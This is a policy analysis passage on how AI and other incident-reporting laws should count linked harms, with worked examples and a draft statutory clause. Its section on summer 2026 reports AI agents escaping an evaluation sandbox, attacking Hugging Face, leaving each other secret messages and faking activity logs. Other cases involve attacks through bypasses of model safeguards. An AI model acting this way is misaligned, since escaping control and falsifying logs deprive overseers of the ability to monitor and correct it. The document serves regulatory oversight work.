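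Suppose a faulty update makes a bank's payment system fail for an hour on three separate days, costing €40,000 each time. No single failure passes either threshold. Together they cost €120,000 and, if the downtime is also added together, last three hours, so the bank has one major incident to report.

Firms must check for recurring incidents every month. The smallest firms, and some others covered by a simplified version of the law, are exempt from the recurring-incident rule.

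#### Network security

Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, made under the EU's network-security directive (NIS2), has almost the same test in Article 4. The incidents must have occurred at least twice within six months and have the same apparent root cause. But the third condition is narrower, because only direct financial losses are added together. The threshold is €500,000 or 5% of the company's annual turnover, whichever is lower.

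A large cloud provider that loses €200,000 in each of three linked incidents must report them because the losses total €600,000. If the same provider has ten short outages that cost it little, Article 4 doesn't count their combined length as one long outage. The check for recurring incidents is quarterly.

#### What "twice within six months" leaves open

Neither regulation makes clear whether every incident in the group has to fall within the same six months. Suppose incidents with one cause occur in January, May and September. Each is less than six months from the next, but the first and last are about eight months apart. On a strict reading, the company can count only two of the three together. On a looser reading, two incidents within six months show that the problem is recurring, and the company then counts every incident with that cause.

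The strict reading fits the wording better, since all the incidents in the group have to meet the conditions, but the looser reading suits the purpose of finding persistent faults. The difference will rarely matter with thresholds this low, but it could decide a case with a billion-dollar threshold.

"Apparent" is the more useful word for AI safety laws to copy, because a firm can't avoid a report by waiting until its investigation confirms that incidents are linked. Drafters still have to specify how broadly to define a cause, as they do in a catastrophe definition.

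An AI law can't adopt the rest of the test unchanged. Under the test, as under the SEC's rule, the company doing the counting is also the victim, so it can see its own losses. A model's developer would be counting other people's losses, so in a monthly check it would compare methods of attack well but total the losses poorly.

### Summary and trend reports for medical devices

Unlike the state AI laws, the EU's medical-device regulation (Regulation 2017/745) separates the question of whether an event is serious enough to report from whether each event needs its own report.

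Under Article 87, a manufacturer normally must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and two days for a serious threat to public health. But the manufacturer may send periodic summary reports instead for similar serious incidents involving the same device or type of device if the root cause is known, the manufacturer has taken corrective action in the field, or the incidents are common and well documented. The authorities must also agree to the format, content and frequency of the summaries.

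This counting rule starts only after the authority knows about the problem. A manufacturer can't decide on its own to hold back the first few reports until it has enough for a summary. An AI law could apply the same rule to attacks that use a published method of getting past a model's safeguards. The developer would report the first attacks one by one, then switch to a monthly table once the agency understood the method and accepted the change.

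Article 88 covers expected side effects and incidents that aren't serious enough to report individually. The manufacturer must report a statistically significant increase in their frequency or severity if it could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks and may lead to unacceptable danger. The manufacturer sets its method and observation period in advance, in its plan for monitoring the device after sale.

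A simple version of the calculation compares the number of incidents with the number expected. If incidents are independent and a developer expects 100 minor ones in a quarter, the usual spread is about √100, or 10. With 140 incidents,

z = (140 − 100) / √100 = 4,

which is far more than chance would normally produce. No one has to know what the incidents cost, or whether they share a cause.

This method has two problems when applied to AI agents. First, attacks in one campaign are not independent, so one criminal who attacks repeatedly can produce a "trend". That may still be worth reporting, but it isn't evidence that the model has become more dangerous. Second, the expected number has to rise with use. With 40% more users it would be 140, and there would be no excess. An agency therefore has good reason to ask questions after a trend report, but the report is a poor basis for suspending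 a model.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has no billion-dollar threshold. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

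One death is enough to make an incident serious, so most cases don't require adding harms together. Harm to property is more difficult to judge because the Act doesn't specify how much is "serious". If one malfunction costs 10,000 people €500 each, it seems natural to count the full €5 million because it all comes from that malfunction. The definition gives little reason to add the losses together if they come from unrelated malfunctions.

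Article 73 sets deadlines for providers of high-risk AI systems to report incidents, once the Act's rules for those systems apply. Providers must generally report within 15 days of becoming aware of an incident, or within 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". They may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

"Widespread infringement" has its own test for linking events. One version covers unlawful acts with common features that the same operator commits at the same time in at least three member states. Links between events therefore shorten the reporting deadline here, rather than determine whether there is anything to report. The Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on Article 73 explains terms such as "indirect causal link", but the voluntary code for general-purpose models has more for drafters who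 need a rule on series of events.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, matters more for frontier developers. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category for the most capable models, to report serious incidents without undue delay. The code sets deadlines of two to 15 days for these reports, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model. The period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, which may be some time after it hears of the harm.

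The code also lets a developer include similar serious incidents in the report on the first one if they occur within the reporting period. Later incidents don't extend the first report's deadline, so a developer can cover ten similar intrusions in a week in one report but can't postpone it by waiting for more.

### Five losses with one cause

Suppose attackers use one method of bypassing a model's safeguards to make its agents attack five companies. The agents work without human supervision, and one targeted correction would have stopped all five attacks. The developer learns of each loss on the day it happens.

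| Date | Loss | Running total | Total for the 90 days up to that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 10 | $150 million | $150 million | $150 million |
| March 2 | $250 million | $400 million | $400 million |
| April 20 | $200 million | $600 million | $450 million |
| June 5 | $250 million | $850 million | $450 million |
| June 30 | $200 million | $1.05 billion | $650 million |

The total losses pass $1 billion on June 30, 171 days after the first loss. They fall within six months, but no 90-day period includes more than $650 million. Under current state laws, on a narrow reading of "incident", these are five separate incidents and none is reportable. Suppose instead that each state counted events that share a specific fault as one incident if they fell within six months.

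The developer compares its records on July 12 and finds the shared method. Under California law, it has discovered the critical safety incident that day and must report it by July 27. Under New York and Illinois law, it must report by the same hour on July 15. A European bank that made the same kind of discovery would generally have to send a first notice within four hours of classifying the series as major. A cloud provider would have to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and a fuller notice within 72 hours.

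Those dates assume that nobody could have formed a reasonable belief earlier. But suppose the fifth victim sent its logs on July 3, giving the developer five files that showed the same method. An official in New York or Illinois could argue that the developer had learned enough facts that day, which makes the report due on July 6. The developer would answer that it hadn't learned that the files matched, because nobody had read them. The official's argument would be weaker under California's law, because "discovering" refers more clearly to the moment when someone noticed.

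A developer may also learn the size of a loss late. If the developer believed on July 12 that the January attack had cost $90 million, its total would have been $990 million. If a revised estimate on August 1 raised the total to $1.05 billion, the reporting period would begin that day, and the reports would be due on August 16 in California and August 4 in the other two states. A developer that expected the January estimate to rise might already have had a reasonable belief in July.

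#### Where the six months begin

A badly worded time limit can remove the duty to report. If the law counts losses "in the six months before discovery", a discovery on July 12 covers only losses since January 12. The January 10 loss is excluded, the total falls to $900 million, and the developer has nothing to report. If it had compared its records on July 10, the whole series would have counted.

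That rule would reward a developer for delaying its search by two days. Measuring the six months between the events themselves avoids the problem.

A regular duty to compare incidents can prevent later attacks as well as bring the deadline forward. With checks on the first of each month, the developer would find the full series on July 1 instead of July 12, a modest gain. More usefully, the April 1 check could link the January and March attacks. A correction made before April 20 would have prevented the other three, which caused $650 million in harm. A quarterly check on April 1 would find the same link, but only because of when these attacks happened.

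### The intrusions of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company had switched off safety filters to measure how well the models could hack, and the models found an unknown flaw and used it to reach the internet. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions in a few hours. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed intrusions by their own systems. In September, Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, described a Reuters report linking OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

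Only California's reporting duty was in force. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services said the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of the three companies' breakouts triggered the law.

A looser counting rule would probably have made no difference, because these accounts mention no injuries and give no damage figure near $1 billion, even for all the intrusions together. There was no duty to report an escape that does little measurable harm.

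#### Did the deceptive-model category apply?

The official's answer is less certain for the fourth kind of incident. Mission Local cites an independent investigation in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs is a fairly clear example of deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring. METR published its report in late August, after the hearing, so Snow may not have known of this finding when he spoke.

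SB 53 excludes incidents during evaluations only in its category for deceptive models, and only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED and Mission Local both describe the exclusion much more broadly, as covering any incident that happens during an evaluation. OpenAI's test measured hacking, so it wasn't obviously designed to make a model deceive its developer.

The remaining question is whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". An official could say that it plainly did, because around 700 agents jointly attacked another company and hid part of what they did. OpenAI could answer that the agents were after the answers to a test, and that nothing showed a greater chance of one incident causing more than $1 billion in damage. Both arguments seem reasonable, but the counting rule affects OpenAI's. If the threshold included a series of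 attacks, evidence that agents could repeat this intrusion at many companies would make a stronger case for increased risk.

#### One report or several

California may soon require reports of events like these. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the governor asked in September for ways to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists expanded incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown among the recommendations he released on November 18. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also asked for a stronger SB 53 about a month after the intrusion. If the reporting threshold falls that far, adding up damage matters less, and the main counting question becomes how many reports a developer must file.

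One report from OpenAI makes sense for the Hugging Face intrusion, since 700 separate forms would add no useful information. The attack involved hundreds of agents and more than one model, but the agents came from the same testing operation and worked on the same target. SB 53 refers to an incident pertaining to "one or more" of a developer's models, so an incident involving several models doesn't need several reports.

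The German website incident is harder to classify. It had a different victim and an earlier date, which suggests a separate report. But if the same weakness in OpenAI's test environment let the agents out both times, the events share a specific fault, and the later report should mention the earlier event. The Next Web describes a breakout lasting months before the Hugging Face attack. If that was one continuous loss of control, the deadline for the first report should have been counted from when OpenAI recognized it, and the July attack should have been reported in an update.

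Anthropic and Meta would each have to file their own reports, because the state duty covers a developer's own models and one company can't be expected to know what happened in another's tests. The companies might all have made the same mistake in isolating their agents, but only a regulator that receives all the reports could see that. The law should therefore require the agency to look for links between different companies' incidents.

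Victims can also report incidents. Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. California lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but SB 53 does not require victims to do so. Cal OES must review reports from developers but may ignore those from the public.

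The agency would also need to match a victim's report with a developer's report on the same attack, or it could count one loss twice. The two reports would contain different facts. Hugging Face, for example, knew which of its systems the attacker had entered, while OpenAI could find out which models had carried out the attack. A shared reference number would let the agency combine the reports without making either side wait for the other.

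A broader law might have covered the Hugging Face attack without any such changes. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed SB 1047 would have done so. He is probably right, because that bill's reporting duty applied to incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request, even if nobody had died or been injured. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had demonstrably increased, much as it could under SB 53's category for deceptive models.

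### Early separate reports or one later report

The five losses illustrate the benefit of requiring reports before a series reaches the threshold. For example, a law could require a developer to report any single attack that caused more than $100 million in damage, within either 15 days, as in California, or 72 hours, as in the other states.

| Loss | Separate report due within 15 days | Separate report due within 72 hours |
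|---|---|---|
| January 10 | January 25 | January 13 |
| March 2 | March 17 | March 5 |
| April 20 | May 5 | April 23 |
| June 5 | June 20 | June 8 |
| June 30 | July 15 | July 3 |

Even with the longer deadline, the agency would have two reports by March 17 and more than a month to ask whether the attacks had a common cause before the third. The combined report would arrive in July, after all the damage was done. It would be useful for deciding what to do next, for instance whether the developer's correction had worked or whether the state should use any emergency power it had.

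Early reports are often wrong or incomplete. A developer that must report within 72 hours may not know who attacked, how much the victim lost or even which model was involved. If the agency gets hundreds of such reports, staff may file them without comparing them and miss an important link between two of them. A combined report shows staff the pattern directly. It also lets the developer correct its loss estimates and describe a shared fault once instead of repeating it in every report.

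A combined report depends on the developer's willingness to look for links between incidents, so a company that doesn't look never has to send one. Separate reports reduce this problem because the agency, or a second developer with a similar fault, can find the link even if the first company misses it.

For serious events, it is better to file separate reports first and a combined report when a link appears. Once the agency understands the cause, it can agree to periodic summaries, as medical-device authorities do. Minor events can go into trend reports from the start. This approach takes more work than filing a single combined report, but most of the extra work is writing a short initial notice.

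The combined report needs its own clause, because an optional amendment won't produce it:

> A developer shall report two or more events as a series within 72 hours of learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that they share a specific fault, occurred within a six-month period, and caused total harm above the threshold. The six months are measured from the first event counted to the last, regardless of when the events were discovered. The report shall list the date and estimated harm of each event and refer to any earlier report on it. A series report does not replace a duty to report any event separately. At least once a month, the developer shall compare events from the preceding two years that it knows or reasonably suspects caused more than $10 million in damage, or any death or serious injury.

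Under this clause, the developer would have to file a series report on the five losses by July 15 if it found the link on July 12, or by July 4 if it found the link in the July 1 check. The $10 million floor keeps small thefts out of the monthly comparison, so a campaign of a thousand $2 million thefts could still go unnoticed unless it showed up in a trend report. The clause also doesn't inform the developer of losses that victims never disclose. An agency that holds reports from both developers and victims could tell the developer when it sees a likely match, and the developer's 72 hours would then run from that notice.

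## Combining the clauses and testing a draft on the same cases

The definition below accepts more than one kind of link between incidents and applies the same limits to each. It is an illustration written for this report, and no legislature has proposed it. It would replace "a single incident" in the state laws with "one incident or a linked group of incidents" and leave their thresholds, conduct list and exclusions unchanged.

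> 1. An incident is one act and all harm resulting from it.
> 2. Two or more incidents are a linked group if they involve the same model, all begin within 12 months of each other, and either:
>    (a) the same people, or AI agents acting together, carry out all of them under one plan; or
>    (b) the same specific defect in the model, or the same bypass of its safeguards, materially contributes to all of them.
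> 3. Everything AI agents do after escaping control together is part of one plan.
> 4. "The same model" includes every version derived from it by further training.
> 5. Using the same model does not by itself link incidents.
> 6. In a linked group, property damage counts only if it comes from an incident that causes at least $1 million in damage across all its victims, before any refund or insurance payment. Deaths and serious injuries have no minimum.
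> 7. Each loss, and each person killed or injured, counts once in a group's total. An incident may belong to more than one group, but each group has its own total.

### What each phrase does

#### "One incident or a linked group"

The first half keeps the present result for a bombing or the release of a pathogen. The second half explicitly allows repeated acts to count. Until 1994, the federal computer-fraud statute did this differently in one offense, which covered damage done "by means of one or more instances of such conduct", according to the amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*. Similar words in SB 1047 would have settled whether three thefts by one agent could count together.

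#### "Under one plan"

In spring 2025, attackers hit two British retailers, Marks & Spencer and the Co-op. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, which the UK insurance industry set up to rate cyberattacks, treated the attacks as one event. Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event* lists the centre's reasons: one attacker was probably responsible for both, the news of both came out in late April, and the methods were similar. The same attacker claimed to have hit a third retailer, Harrods, at about that time, but the centre left it out because there was too little information about the cause and effects of that attack.

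The illustrative clause doesn't require similar methods, because they are only evidence of a plan. EuRepoC, a European database of cyber incidents, similarly defines a cyber campaign as operations that may differ technically but share "an overarching strategic objective". But an objective is a looser link than a plan, and too loose for a law with a threshold, because most extortion gangs have the same objective of making money.

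The Harrods decision shows why the law should state how sure a regulator must be, since the regulator could easily have little evidence beyond a claim of responsibility. "More likely than not" would be a sensible standard for a duty to assess risk.

#### "The same specific defect" or "the same bypass"

A defect or bypass is specific if one targeted correction would probably have prevented the incidents. The defect or bypass must be in the model or its safeguards, not in the victims' software.

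The incidents in a group must all share the same plan or all share the same fault, which prevents long chains of links. If a gang uses a published bypass in only two of its twelve attacks, only those two count together with the attacks of strangers who copied the bypass.

#### "Some period of 12 months"

This is a rolling period, and it applies to when the incidents begin, not to when the harm appears.

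#### "Every version derived from it"

This phrase prevents an update from restarting the total. The term "substantial modification" from the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would be a poor substitute. The bill defines it as a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new risk assessment, such as adding a feature or releasing a model weight. That definition works for deciding when to assess a model again. But if a substantial modification also marked the start of a new model, a developer could restart the total by adding a feature, even if the dangerous behaviour stayed the same.

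#### "Use of the same model is not itself a link"

Without this sentence, a regulator could describe a model's general ability to write malicious code as its "defect" and combine the harm from every attack that used it. But the sentence also excludes large totals of unconnected harm, even if the legislature would want to know about them.

#### The $1 million minimum

US terrorism insurance sets a minimum loss for each attack and a threshold for the year's total. Under the US Treasury's *Title I of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, a consolidated text with amendments up to 2019, the Secretary of the Treasury can't certify an attack as terrorism unless it causes more than $5 million in property and casualty insurance losses. The government then shares insurers' costs only if certified attacks in a calendar year cause more than $200 million in insured losses. Thirty-four certified attacks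 causing $6 million in insured losses each would pass the annual threshold, with a total of $204 million. Fifty attacks at $4.9 million each wouldn't count towards it, even though their losses would total $245 million.

The attacks can have different attackers or causes. Each needs only its own certificate, so an official checks every attack before it counts towards the total. An AI law that relies on developers to do the counting lacks this check, which is a reason to also require a link between the harms.

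A minimum also needs a rule about which losses it includes. The US Treasury's regulations (2024) count amounts payable under a property and casualty policy even if the policyholder declined terrorism cover or must ultimately bear the cost. The words "before any refund or insurance payment" have a similar purpose here. Without them, the total could exclude a $5 million theft because a bank had reimbursed the victim.

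Whether a clause applies its minimum before or after joining incidents can also change the result. According to SC Magazine UK's *Cyber Events Now Assessed on Severity*, the Cyber Monitoring Centre considers events that affect several organizations and have a potential impact above £100 million. One event can include several attacks, so three linked attacks of £40 million each could qualify together, but none would qualify if each had to pass £100 million first. The illustrative clause applies its minimum before joining the incidents, so the minimum has to be low.

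Even at $1 million, the minimum can exclude a serious campaign. Suppose one agent steals $500 from each of three million people over a year. The thefts belong to one plan and total $1.5 billion, but none of them counts. A developer could also try to avoid the threshold by describing one $3 million attack as four attacks of $750,000. One more sentence would fix most of this:

> For the minimum in paragraph 6, all damage done under one plan on one day counts as damage from one incident.

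The agent's thefts average more than $4 million a day, so they would then count.

#### Counting each loss once

Under the terrorism insurance law, if another federal program has already paid for a loss, the Treasury reduces its own payment by that amount. This prevents duplicate compensation, but the loss still counts towards the $200 million total. An AI law needs a different rule, because the total determines whether the harms reach the catastrophe threshold.

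When a customer and the bank that reimbursed the customer both report a theft, the same money can appear twice, but it counts once under paragraph 7.

### Six cases

Each case below meets the conduct and causation requirements and involves one model, with two versions of it in case F. The thresholds come from the state laws and are more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

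| Case | What happens | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | One release of a nerve agent | 80 deaths |
| B | One group makes 40 attacks in three weeks, at $30 million each | $1.2 billion |
| C | 300 unconnected thefts in a year, at $4 million each | $1.2 billion |
| D | 25 people who don't know each other use one published bypass over five months, at $45 million each | $1.125 billion |
| E | A group of agents escapes together through one gap in a test environment and harms 12 firms in four days, at $90 million each | $1.08 billion |
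| F | 55 separate serious injuries over 14 months, 30 from one version of a model and 25 from the next | 55 injuries |

In cases B to F, the incidents are evenly spread. Nobody has found a shared plan, defect or bypass in C or F.

In the next table, "caught" means the harm passes a threshold under the wording, "missed" means it doesn't, and "arguable" means reasonable readers could disagree. All the wordings use the same thresholds, so the table compares only their counting rules.

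| Wording | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a single incident" | Caught | Arguable | Missed | Missed | Arguable | Missed |
| "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| One incident, or a "series" or "related incidents", undefined | Caught | Caught | Arguable | Arguable | Caught | Arguable |
| Occurrences "having the same origin" | Caught | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Caught | Arguable |
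| Events that share a specific fault, with no time limit | Caught | Arguable | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| All harm involving one model, with no time limit | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Arguable |
| All harm involving one model in any 12 months | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| The combined clause | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |

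New York's original RAISE Act had no wording on how to count related harms. Read literally, it gives the same results as the row that counts all harm involving one model with no time limit.

Case A has the same result under every wording, so testing a draft on cases like it checks only the size of the threshold, not the counting rule.

B and C both total $1.2 billion. The thefts in C are smaller and spread over a longer time, but a linking test separates the two cases because one group made all the attacks in B, while only the model connects the thefts in C. Under "a single incident", B is probably 40 incidents, though a court might treat three weeks of attacks by one group as one. Under the specific-fault wording, the result depends on whether the group got past the safeguards through the same weakness in at least 34 of the 40 attacks, since 33 come to only $990 million. Under the combined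 clause, the group's plan is enough to link the attacks, whichever weaknesses it used.

C is certain to count only if the law adds up harm by model. One could argue that C also counts under "related" or "same origin", because neither wording rules out the model itself as the link between the harms.

The combined clause and the wording that California deleted differ mainly on Case D. The deleted wording, "scheme, or course of conduct", doesn't count the twenty-five strangers' attacks together, because the strangers have no common scheme. The combined clause does, because they all used the same bypass.

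The wording "a single incident" supports counting the losses together more strongly in E than in B, because all the losses in E arise from one escape. Paragraph 3 of the combined clause settles whether the losses count together, without requiring anyone to work out what the agents were planning.

In case F, the model-level count reaches the threshold only if the two versions count as one model, which gives a total of 55 injuries. Separately, the versions' totals of 30 and 25 are both too low. Under the 12-month rule, F falls short either way, because at an even pace no 12-month period includes more than about 47 injuries. The combined clause doesn't cover F because the injuries lack a link and happened too slowly. If investigators later found one defect in both versions, the specific-fault wording would cover the injuries, but the combined clause still wouldn't.

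The combined clause has no arguable results, but this is partly because the table assumes all the facts are known. If nobody could identify the attackers in B, the clause would be as uncertain there as "same origin" is. Test cases written alongside a definition also tend to favour it, so a reviewer should add cases from people who dislike the draft.

### Errors under two purposes

Whether a result is an error depends on what the law is for. If the law is meant to prevent sudden disasters, where harm grows too fast for anyone to step in, it should cover A and E but not C, D or F. B is borderline because three weeks gives the developer some time to react, so neither result for B is an error.

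If the law's purpose is instead to deal with cumulative harm, it should cover any model whose total qualifying harm exceeds a threshold, however slowly that harm accumulates. All six cases then belong in the definition, including F, where the second version continues the harm that the first began.

| Wording | Errors if the purpose is sudden disaster | Errors if the purpose is cumulative harm |
|---|---|---|
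| "a single incident" | May miss E | Misses C, D and F; may miss B and E |
| "scheme, or course of conduct" | None | Misses C, D and F |
| "series" or "related incidents" | May include C, D and F | May miss C, D and F |
| "same origin" | May include C, D and F | May miss B, C, D and F |
| Specific fault | Includes D | Misses C and F; may miss B |
| One model, no time limit | Includes C and D; may include F | May miss F |
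| One model, any 12 months | Includes C and D | Misses F |
| Combined clause | Includes D | Misses C and F |

The number of errors is a poor guide to how serious they are. Under the sudden-disaster purpose, "a single incident" might make only one error, excluding E, where escaped agents are attacking a new firm every few hours. The combined clause also makes one error, including D. If the consequence is a risk assessment, the developer has to do some extra analysis of a bypass that it should probably have fixed anyway.

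Under the cumulative purpose, the combined clause wrongly leaves out both C and F, but for different reasons. The clause is designed to exclude unconnected harm, so changing its numbers would not bring in C. It could cover F if the injuries came from a shared defect and the period were longer.

### Changing the period

The next table shows the largest total the combined clause could reach in each linked case if its 12-month period were shorter. It treats five months as 150 days.

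| Period | B | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $180 million | $45 million | $810 million |
| 7 days | $420 million | $90 million | $1.08 billion |
| 30 days | $1.2 billion | $225 million | $1.08 billion |
| 90 days | $1.2 billion | $675 million | $1.08 billion |
| 180 days | $1.2 billion | $1.125 billion | $1.08 billion |

A 30-day period removes D and keeps B and E, so the combined clause makes no errors under the sudden-disaster purpose. A three-day period is too short even for the runaway agents. Any period from 180 days to 12 months gives the same results in all six cases. If F had a shared defect, a 13-month period would be just long enough to include 51 of the injuries, and F would change from missed to caught.

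### Changing the minimum size

Under the combined clause, a minimum above $30 million per incident excludes case B, one above $45 million excludes case D, and one above $90 million excludes case E. The minimum for terrorism insurance is one-fortieth of the yearly threshold. At the same ratio, an AI law with a $1 billion threshold would have a $25 million minimum, which would keep all three cases but exclude a campaign of 100 attacks that each cause $20 million in harm.

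Case C shows how a minimum can seem to make a link unnecessary. If the rule that adds up all harm involving one model in any 12 months had a $5 million minimum, it would exclude every $4 million theft and give the same six results as the combined clause. Shortening the rule's period to six months instead would also give those results, because the thefts in any six months total only about $600 million.

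But both matches depend on the numbers in C. If each unconnected theft cost $8 million, each would exceed the $5 million minimum and together they would total $2.4 billion in the year, of which the six-month version would count about $1.2 billion. Both versions of the model-level rule would then cover C, but the combined clause would still exclude it. Testing only the original six cases would not reveal this difference.

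### Changing the threshold

The property cases were designed to fall close to $1 billion, so small changes in the threshold alter the results. If the threshold is "more than $1.1 billion", the combined clause misses E. If it is "more than $1.15 billion", the clause also misses D. B totals exactly $1.2 billion, so it would meet a threshold of "at least $1.2 billion" but not "more than $1.2 billion".

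The casualty threshold has the same effect on A, which would not have qualified under the July version of SB 53 because that version set the threshold at more than 100 people.

Another way to see how secure a result is would be to remove incidents one at a time.

| Case | Incidents | How many can drop out before the combined clause misses the case |
|---|---|---|
| B | 40 attacks | 6 |
| D | 25 attacks | 2 |
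| E | 12 attacks | None |

If a developer showed that three of the 25 people in D had used a different bypass, the total would fall to $990 million. In E, correcting a single mistaken attribution would bring the total to no more than $1 billion. Correcting $80 million of double counting would do the same, since it would leave exactly $1 billion.

Loss estimates are also much less precise than these totals. Computer Weekly reports that the Cyber Monitoring Centre put the cost of the Marks & Spencer and Co-op attacks at between £270 million and £440 million, or about 24% either side of the midpoint. The same uncertainty around E's $1.08 billion gives a range from about $820 million to $1.34 billion, which crosses the threshold. The ranges for B and D would cross it too. People could then dispute the result even if they all agreed about the links.

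A law can deal with this by specifying which estimate to use. A central estimate is reasonable for a risk assessment. Before a model can be suspended, a legislature might require that the total be more likely than not to exceed the threshold, or that even the low estimate exceed it.

Inflation changes the threshold more slowly. At 3% a year, an attack that costs $800 million at today's prices would cost more than $1 billion in eight years, enough to pass an unchanged $1 billion threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise the computing, revenue and spending amounts that decide which developers it covers, and inflation is one of the factors to consider. This power does not extend to the $1 billion threshold for property damage. For terrorism insurance, Congress instead raised the yearly threshold in steps, from $100 million in 2015 to $200 million in 2020. Insured losses of $150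 million would have passed the threshold in 2016, when it was $120 million, but not in 2018, when it was $160 million.

### A checklist for reviewing a draft

1. Find the words that decide which harms count together, and check that they apply to both casualties and property damage. If there are no such words, ask the drafter whether every event counts separately or all of them count together.
2. Follow the cross-references. The July print of the FRONTIER Act refers to "subsection (t) of section 2", but the definitions in that section have numbers, and the one it means is paragraph 20. A wrong reference to the definition of "incident" could remove the counting rule from a provision that needs it.
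3. Check whether the threshold is "more than" or "at least". The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives the amounts as "50+" casualties and "$1B+" in damage. Under the bill, exactly 50 casualties or exactly $1 billion isn't enough. Read the text, not the summary.
4. Take two incidents that have nothing in common except the model. If the draft joins them, make sure that the legislature wants a running total.
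5. Replace the human attacker with a group of escaped agents, then with someone whom nobody can identify. The draft should still give an answer, or at least say how much proof a link needs.
6. Ask how broadly a regulator could describe the shared defect, and how narrowly the developer could. If both descriptions fit the words, the draft needs a limit such as a targeted correction.
7. Mark the first and last day of the period. Check whether it can start on any date, and whether the date of the act or the date of the harm decides what falls inside it.
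8. Decide whether incidents from before the law took effect count. The yearly threshold for terrorism insurance applies only to attacks after March 31, 2006. Developers may also need time to set up their records, as one commenter told the SEC about keeping details of small incidents.
9. Release a new version of the model halfway through the harm. If the total goes back to zero, check that the new version really is a different model.
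10. Apply the minimum size to one large attack on many people and to many small thefts under one plan. Then try to avoid it by splitting an attack into parts.
11. Look for the same loss in the reports of the victim, the bank and the insurer, and for the same person in two incidents. Each should count once.
12. Replace every exact loss with a range, and see whether the draft specifies which figure to use when the range includes the threshold.
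13. Write down the result you want in each of the six cases before applying the words. Afterwards, change one fact at a time: remove an incident, double the losses, or halve the time between them.
14. Repeat the test for every duty, power, protection or immunity that uses the definition.
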